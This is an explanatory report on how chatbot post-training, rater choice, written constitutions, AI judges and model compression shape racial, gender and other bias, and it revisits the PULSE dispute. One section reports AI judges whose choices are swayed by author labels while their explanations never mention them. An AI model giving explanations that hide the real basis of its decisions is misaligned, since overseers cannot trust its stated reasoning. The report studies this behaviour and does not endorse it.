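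| Comparison | Base | Post-trained | Base, in years of education | Post-trained, in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 50.6% | 53.2% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black over white | 50.5% | 52.4% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled over non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Post-training seems mainly to have made the models respond more strongly to everything in the résumé, including a slight preference for women and Black candidates that the base models already had. The base models chose almost at random. Wang and colleagues stress that post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, but it also made the models three to five times as sensitive to education, experience and skills. Relative to those qualifications, the two advantages grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the penalty for disability shrank.

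This makes over-correction less likely to be the whole explanation, since that would fit better if the base models had favoured white men. It could still be the whole explanation for GPT-3.5's successors, which may have started with a different bias. Wang and colleagues also found some evidence that post-training teaches fairness group by group. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model, conversations advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race.

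*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, using names instead of stated identities. The main new bias it reports was against older applicants, whom the post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back. Post-training also made the models agree with one another more, which raised the share of applicants rejected by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%. In Olmo, the age bias came from the example answers the model was trained on before preference training.

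*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) measured gender bias after each stage of training, though in stories about workers instead of hiring decisions. Four successive versions of Olmo 3 7B were asked to write about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. Most of the shift therefore came before preference training. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the example answers, too small a difference to explain the shift.

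These experiments come close to isolating the role of raters, but none does. Researchers could settle the question by training a copy of one model only on human preferences and comparing how the copy and the original treat race and gender on the same résumés. Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of all post-training, and Gadhia and colleagues did not test hiring. Bone and colleagues tested Olmo's intermediate versions on job applications, but the bias they traced to a particular stage was age bias.

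The reversal is nonetheless hard to reconcile with the claim that models simply inherit raters' prejudices. If raters shared the average employer's preference for white names and passed it on unchanged, newer models should favour those names too. Either the raters' choices didn't reflect that preference, or another part of training outweighed it.

Raters could still have contributed to the newer models' preference for women and Black applicants. A rater who privately prefers white applicants may mark down a chatbot's answer that openly favours one, and the model would then learn the rater's public standard instead of the private prejudice. But ratings of single hiring decisions would do little to correct a bias in either direction, for the same reason that raters miss dialect prejudice.

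## Changing the raters, the counting of votes, or the use of people at all

A developer who suspects that ratings carry prejudice can hire different raters, count their votes differently, or replace them with a model that applies written principles. Anthropic and OpenAI use written principles, and researchers have run a controlled test of that approach on a complete chatbot. The evidence for changing the raters or the counting comes from smaller experiments, which mostly measured something other than racial or gender bias.

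### Different raters

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is one of the largest public attempts to recruit a wider range of raters. For it, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

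The project's main lesson is that a varied panel achieves little if the answers it chooses from are all alike. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples in each country, and asked them to choose among answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers nearly always reflected secular and individualist values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time, so raters who wanted one usually couldn't vote for it. Likewise, if all four stories about a nurse call the nurse "she", choosing among them can't teach the model to write anything else.

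Asking a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised that figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models to favour particular values. With ordinary answers, including those in PRISM, the tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. With the more varied answers, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. The experiments show that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but they don't show that the new panel makes a chatbot fairer.

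*PLURAL* (2026) replaces raters with software that turns answers from a long-running international values survey into about 500,000 artificial comparisons, representing people in 20 countries. Training on these comparisons reduced the error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. Matching a country's values is a different goal from removing prejudice, because its prevailing values can include prejudice against women or minorities.

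A representative panel cancels out a prejudice only if the groups on it have opposite preferences. Suppose raters from group A prefer Standard American English to African American English (AAE) 62% of the time, and raters from group B do so 57% of the time. A panel that is 90% A and 10% B prefers the standard dialect 61.5% of the time. Changing the panel to 60% A and 40% B lowers the rate to 60%. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the best possible model would then use the standard dialect about 98% of the time instead of about 99%. The majority can also outvote a minority on every question, even on a representative panel.

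### Different ways of counting

Jury learning lets a developer decide whose votes count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) applied it to software that detects toxic comments. Their model learns to predict how each rater would score a comment, rather than learning one verdict per comment. A developer then specifies a jury of 12, such as six women and six men with a certain racial mix. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and takes the median of those averages.

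On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.87 for white raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. Most of the improvement came from using information about individual raters, not just their groups. Across all raters, the average error was 0.90 for the standard classifier, 0.81 for a version given only the groups each rater belonged to, and 0.61 for the full model. This fits the earlier evidence that a rater's race or gender is a weak predictor of how that person will rate.

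Gordon and colleagues asked online community moderators to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool of raters, which was 74% white, and they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The new jurors may not account for all of the changes, because the comparison also replaced the model, and the changed decisions were not necessarily fairer.

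Another approach keeps everyone's ratings but trains the chatbot for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the usual objective with

the lowest average reward in any group − β × KL.

The method uses a separate reward model for each group. Software assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The chatbot then learns, at each step of its training, from the reward model of the group that is currently worst off.

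Suppose a chatbot has 80 white users and 20 Black users, half of them men and half women, and can answer in one of three styles. The table shows how satisfied each group would be, from 0 to 10.

| Style | White users (80) | Black men (10) | Black women (10) | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Maximising the average selects style 1, which is useless to every Black user. If the developer defines two groups by race, Black users average 0, 6 and 5 for the three styles, so the worst-group rule selects style 2. If the developer also divides Black users by gender, the lowest group scores are 0, 2 and 5, and the rule selects style 3. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of groups determines which style the rule selects.

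Letting software find the groups avoids official categories, but somebody still has to choose how many groups to look for. The software may also divide people by whether they prefer long or short answers and miss race altogether. The worst-served group could also be the prejudiced one. If some raters are satisfied only by answers that insult a minority, the rule would make the chatbot more likely to give them. Jury learning has a similar weakness. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend publishing each jury's composition so that people can object to it.

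Chakraborty and colleagues tested groups that differed in taste, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When the data had ten majority raters for every minority rater, an ordinary reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained with that reward model beat the original chatbot 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With the worst-group method, those win rates were 57.5% and 60%.

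That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because its reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. An ordinary chatbot trained on an equal split scored 56% and 52% for the two groups. The method's remaining advantage for the second group is eight percentage points, measured on only 50 prompts. The experiment reasonably demonstrates that the rule can work, but it used no human raters and did not measure racial or gender bias.

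### Written principles instead of raters

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced a way to train a chatbot to avoid harm without people labelling harmful answers. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow the principles, then picks which of two answers better fits a given principle. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, as they would use raters' choices. The original method replaced human feedback only on harm, and Anthropic still used human feedback to make the chatbot helpful.

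Anyone can read a principle and argue with it, which is an advantage over relying on raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts this openness with the opaque choices of crowd-workers. But somebody has to choose the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not track.

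*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had tried to limit the majority's power. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each proposal's score was

share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree.

Proposals needed a score of about 0.72. If the two groups contain 70% and 30% of participants, a proposal with 98% support in the larger group and 65% in the smaller scores 0.64 and fails, although 88% of all participants agree with it. A proposal with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

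This protects a minority only if its members vote alike and the software puts them in a group of their own. If Black participants make up 10% of each of two groups and all reject a proposal that everyone else accepts, the proposal still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. The final constitution includes principles against racism and sexism. It leaves out a suggestion from the researchers that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and a participant's proposal that nobody should train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

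Huang and colleagues trained one chatbot on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. They then tested both for bias on BBQ, which asks questions such as which of two people committed a crime, without giving enough information to answer. The chatbot trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. People found the two about equally helpful.

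This is the best evidence that the choice of principles can affect bias in a complete chatbot. It does not show that principles work better than raters, because both chatbots used principles. In a separate test of political views, the public version declined to give an opinion more often. Declining to guess is the right response to BBQ's ambiguous questions, so general caution could explain part of its better score. BBQ's questions also mention groups openly, so the result provides little evidence about covert prejudice such as dialect bias.

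### Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026 (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). The new document replaces the list of separate principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers, and the company can use both to train later versions.

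OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive questions, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed parts of the Spec where they differed. The company cautioned that the model had been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. A model that replaces raters can therefore still reflect raters' preferences.

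In a follow-up project, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people for the reasons behind their choices and collected about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn about the law and avoid repeating the stereotype. But one criterion called for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone without scolding, and the condensed version of the data kept neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Written criteria at least let a developer find and remove a prejudiced reason, which isn't possible when people only click on the answer they prefer.

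Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, so they are not evidence that finished chatbots treat groups equally. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Prejudice in AI judges

A model that ranks answers can also be biased. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts, each with an invented label about its author or origin. They then swapped the labels, which included male and female, and Black and white. Each model's choices were affected by some of the labels, and the effects of date and education were particularly strong. Swapping "new" and "old" on pieces of creative writing changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points. Its explanations never mentioned the dates, much as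 the hiring models' explanations left out race and gender.

The evidence on race and gender is less consistent. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers strongly favoured authors from prestigious institutions, while the effect of gender varied. Some preferences appeared in finer-grained scores but not in the final ratings. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit in which GPT models treated Black mortgage applicants worse than otherwise identical applicants, the opposite of the pattern in most recent résumé tests.

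Hiding the writer's identity may not prevent bias. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), when GPT-4o gave a definite answer about a student's gender from their essay, it was right about 86–96% of the time. Its essay scores were biased by students' first language whether or not it identified that language correctly.

These tests are only indirect evidence about chatbot training, where both answers usually come from a model and have no human author. The greater risk there is that the judge prefers an answer because it fits a stereotype. *BiasScope* (2026) lists this among the biases to test for in AI judges, but the list does not show how common the problem is. A single AI judge could also do more damage than a single human rater, because it applies the same bias to every comparison and no other raters with different views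 offset it.

Like human raters, an AI judge that compares two answers to one prompt would miss dialect prejudice. Software could easily write the same prompt in two dialects and ask the judge whether the chatbot's answers treat the two users equally. But both constitutions that Huang and colleagues tested contain only instructions for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

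## Whether the failures share a common cause

In June 2020 AI researchers argued in public about whether bias comes mainly from data or from the choices of the people who build a system. The argument began when a program called PULSE turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face.

### The dispute over PULSE

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, built at Duke University, that can turn a tiny picture of a face, as small as 16 × 16 pixels, into a sharp one of 1,024 × 1,024. Many different faces would shrink to the same few pixels, so the program can't recover the original. Instead, it searches the faces that StyleGAN, an existing image generator, can produce until it finds one that shrinks to the pixels it was given.

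Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the Obama picture by writing on Twitter, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Both quotations are in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020).

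LeCun then clarified that he had meant that data was the cause in this case, not that it is the only cause. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reprints his list of five causes: the data, the features (the details of the input that a model uses), the model's architecture, the objective and the way people use the system. He still considered data the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks now learn their own features instead of using ones designed by engineers. His preferred remedy was to show the network each category of example equally often during training.

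One critic answered that this remedy is itself a choice about the algorithm. Another, the computer scientist Charles Isbell, said that blaming data takes responsibility away from a system's designers. LeCun had also said that engineers who build products need to worry about bias more than researchers do. David Ha of Google objected that telling engineers to retrain on unbiased data does little to help them while researchers measure progress on biased data.

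Gebru argued more broadly, in a conference tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, that fairness is not just about datasets or mathematics but "about society as well". She and LeCun were partly answering different questions, since he was explaining why one program drew white faces while she was asking what it would take to stop AI from harming marginalised people.

Much of the quarrel was about LeCun's manner. He ended a 17-tweet thread by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion. Several researchers found this condescending towards an expert on the subject, while others thought he was arguing in good faith. On 25 June he said he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that his way of communicating had become the story. Gebru answered that it had become the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalisation. LeCun left Twitter three days later, asking people to stop attacking Gebru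 and his other critics.

### What the evidence on PULSE supports

Menon and colleagues tested several explanations for PULSE's bias. Changing the region of StyleGAN's faces that PULSE searched made no apparent difference, nor did starting the search from many random points. PULSE found a matching face somewhat less often for Black people (79%) than for white people (83%), but this gap was too small to explain the results. The researchers concluded that the bias came mainly from StyleGAN, citing an earlier study in which 73% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10% were Black.

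This supports LeCun, but other evidence suggests that the search method mattered too. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model with a different search and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). A few pictures are weak evidence, but *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) found a similar difference with pictures of cats and dogs. PULSE favoured whichever animal was in the majority, while a method called posterior sampling was relatively balanced.

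Suppose 80% of the faces that fit a blurred picture are white and 20% are Black. A program that always returns the most common kind will draw a white face every time, while one that picks at random from the matching faces, as posterior sampling does, will draw a Black face a fifth of the time. Both programs draw more white faces because of the data, but the first program's selection rule raises the white share from 80% to 100%.

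The builders also missed the problem before release. They had tested PULSE on a standard collection of celebrity faces and noticed the bias only with other photographs. In a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, they said these were problems "that we weren't initially thinking about". Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, told The Verge that failing to test on people of colour was astounding negligence.

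### Bias that grows while the data stay the same

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, took up the argument the next year in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), which rejects the belief that a model merely reflects its data. As *Bias in the Machine* summarises her argument, developers can repair data only if they know in advance which groups are at risk and have labelled those groups throughout the dataset. They seldom meet both conditions, and changing the model's design can be less work.

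Her main evidence comes from compression, which shrinks a model so it can run on devices such as phones. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. They then trained versions in which they removed 95% of the weights, the numbers a network learns. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the share of men wrongly labelled blond rose by half, compared with a 6% rise for women.

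Those figures exaggerate the contrast because the men's rate started very low. It rose from 0.9% to about 1.4%, while the women's rose from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The rate of the opposite mistake, overlooking blond hair, rose more for women (from 19% to 27%) than for men (from 63% to 68%). The clearest difference was between young men, whose total error rate rose by 8%, and older men, whose rate rose by 49%. Compression therefore increased errors unevenly, but not always more for the rarer group.

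Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested another form of compression, which stores each weight less precisely. They asked three small chatbots 12,148 questions, five times each, from BBQ, the test in which the right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. When they cut the precision from 16 bits to 3, the models began giving stereotyped answers to 6%, 18% and 21% of the questions they had never answered that way at 16 bits. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76% to 63%.

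Some of the change in the models' answers is general damage from compression. On questions where the models had nearly always chosen the stereotype, they chose it less often after compression. But overall, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Random guessing would produce about 33%, and one model, Mistral-7B, went above that, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that compression weakened the models' learned habit of withholding judgement and left in place the older associations from pretraining.

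The training data stayed the same in both experiments, so the data alone cannot explain the change. Compression and data together produced these errors. The data influenced who was affected, since blond men were rare in the photographs and the stereotypes probably came from pretraining text.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, consider "biased data" too vague a diagnosis to guide a repair. They list seven sources:

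- Historical bias arises when accurate data describe an unfair world, as when word vectors link nurses with women.
- Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some people.
- Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse one for some groups. It includes the prejudices of people who label data.
- Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for whom the same signs mean different things. For example, software can mistake a local rapper's lyrics for a threat when young people in Chicago post them.
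- Learning bias arises when a choice such as the objective or compression makes existing differences larger.
- Evaluation bias arises when the test data or the overall score hide a group's errors.
- Deployment bias arises when people use a system in ways its builders did not plan for.

The first version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had no category for learning bias, but the later version added one and cited Hooker's work. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) gives an example of what can happen in use. When a risk tool recommended granting bail, judges in Kentucky overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

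Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary colleagues to show why the list is useful. One builds a model that misses heart attacks in women, and improves it by adding more women's records. The other builds a hiring model that learns from human ratings and marks women down. Adding more women to the data doesn't change this, because the new examples have the same unfair ratings. The same fix works for only one model, which suggests that the causes differ.

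### The repair as a test of cause

The table applies this test to the main cases. The year is when the bias became public.

| Year | System | Who was disadvantaged | Where the bias entered | What repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | St George's admissions program | Women and racial minorities | Selectors' past decisions | None tested; the school changed its procedures |
| 2016 | COMPAS | Black defendants, judged by false positives | Unequal rearrest rates | None satisfies both standards of fairness |
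| 2018 | Amazon's recruiting tool | Women | Past résumés | None; Amazon edited it, then dropped it |
| 2018 | Gender classifiers | Darker-skinned women | Probably too few examples | New versions, probably trained on more varied faces |
| 2019 | Health-care program | Black patients | Spending as the label | A label that included health |
| 2019 | Abusive-language classifiers | Speakers of African American English (AAE) | Raters who lacked context | Context changed the ratings; nobody retrained the classifiers on them |
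| 2020 | PULSE | People of colour | StyleGAN's mostly white faces and the search method | A different search gave more varied faces |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion | Women and people with darker skin | Captioned web pictures | No complete repair |
| 2024 | Language models judging dialect | AAE speakers | Mostly pretraining text | None reliable |
| 2025 | Chatbots screening résumés | Men and white applicants, slightly | Partly post-training | Editing the model's activations |
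| 2025 | Chatbots in a hiring game | Invented groups, varying by run | A reward for successful hires only | A bonus for variety |
| 2026 | pymetrics hiring games | Black and Asian applicants for some jobs | Probably likeness to current staff | None tested |

The health-care program provides the clearest evidence, because the researchers changed the label but kept the same patients and learning method. The evidence on faces is less direct. According to the magazine Prospect, IBM responded to criticism partly by building a new dataset with images from Bollywood films, and better data improved results on darker faces. But the companies may have changed other things in the same releases.

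More data would not settle the dispute over COMPAS, because the two standards of fairness conflict whenever the groups' recorded rearrest rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Even an accurate record of crime would remove the conflict only if the groups offended at the same rate.

A repair can also reduce bias without changing its original cause. For example, editing a chatbot's activations removes most of the effect of a name on a résumé, whatever part of training produced it. The test is therefore most informative when it changes only one suspected cause, whether or not the bias then shrinks.

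According to an article in Tech Policy Press, such faults probably can't be located. The article lists four possible sources of the problem with Amazon's tool: the training data, the choice of algorithm, the marginalisation of women in technology and the belief that an algorithm can be fair. It's unclear which was at fault, since no published repair worked. In the health-care case, however, changing the label removed most of the disparity without any change in society. The social causes still matter, since they explain why hospitals spent less on equally ill Black patients.

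### Three candidates for a single cause

One possible common cause is that the systems learned from data that recorded a prejudiced world. This explains St George's, where the program copied selectors who had discriminated, and the stereotypes that language models learned from text. It does not explain the hiring game, in which the models had no record of the four invented groups and all applicants were equally good. It only partly explains the health-care program. The hospital's records reflected unequal treatment, but they included patients' illnesses as well as their costs, and the developer chose to predict costs.

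An objective that rewards average success better explains the hiring game, where the models earned as many points on average by segregating the groups as by mixing them. It also fits face and speech recognition, where mistakes on a small group barely affect the average, and the science careers advertisement, which reached fewer women because they cost more to reach. But it doesn't explain St George's, where giving women and minorities more weight in the objective would have made the program copy the selectors' decisions about them more closely, including the unfair ones. Nor does it explain the health-care program, which predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so weighting the groups equally would have changed little.

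The third possible common cause is that builders did not test their results by group. This explains how PULSE's bias reached the public unnoticed, and how companies could sell gender classifiers that failed on a third of darker-skinned women. Yet pymetrics tested every model by race before release, and disparities still appeared among real applicants. British police leaders knew that their face search produced more false matches for Black and Asian people, but still went back to the less strict threshold.

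Missing tests are also a common reason why biases last, whatever started them, while the other two candidates explain how biases start. In the 2019 version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag write that thin training data probably caused the errors in face analysis, and that the standard test collections failed to reveal them. Testing by group would not have removed the errors, but it would have given the companies a reason to do so before release.

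None of the three explains every case, and most cases involve more than one. In every case, though, the builders optimised or checked a quantity that left out something that mattered to the people affected. That description fits even COMPAS, where satisfying one standard of fairness means failing the other. But it is too broad to help a developer decide whether to collect more images of faces, change a label or alter the objective.

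### Raters as data and as objective

Rater feedback fits both of the first two candidate causes. A rater's choice starts as data in the form of a label on a pair of answers. Under Suresh and Guttag's framework, a prejudiced choice would count as measurement bias. Collecting more choices from the same raters would not help, just as more women's résumés did not help the imaginary hiring model. The labels on abusive tweets had this fault. Maarten Sap, who led that study, told Fortune (2019) that the original raters "just didn't know the context".

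In RLHF, the reward model then makes raters' choices part of the objective. Training on that objective can amplify a small preference, which is closer to learning bias. A chatbot can therefore end up more biased than its raters, whereas an abusive-language classifier that learned its raters' verdicts perfectly would be as biased as they were.

The two parts need different fixes. In the earlier example, a 60:40 preference for Standard American English became 98% at β = 0.1. Recruiting new raters with only a 55:45 preference would lower that figure to 88%, while keeping the old raters and raising β to 1 would lower it to 60%. Doing both would lower it to 55%. Changing the objective helps more than changing the raters here, but a higher β also makes the chatbot learn less from the raters about accuracy and helpfulness, and keeps it closer to whatever prejudices the base model had.

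Neither repair corrects a bias that the raters' comparisons cannot reveal, such as dialect prejudice in career advice. Finding such a bias requires testing by group, and the third candidate cause is that builders neglect this testing.
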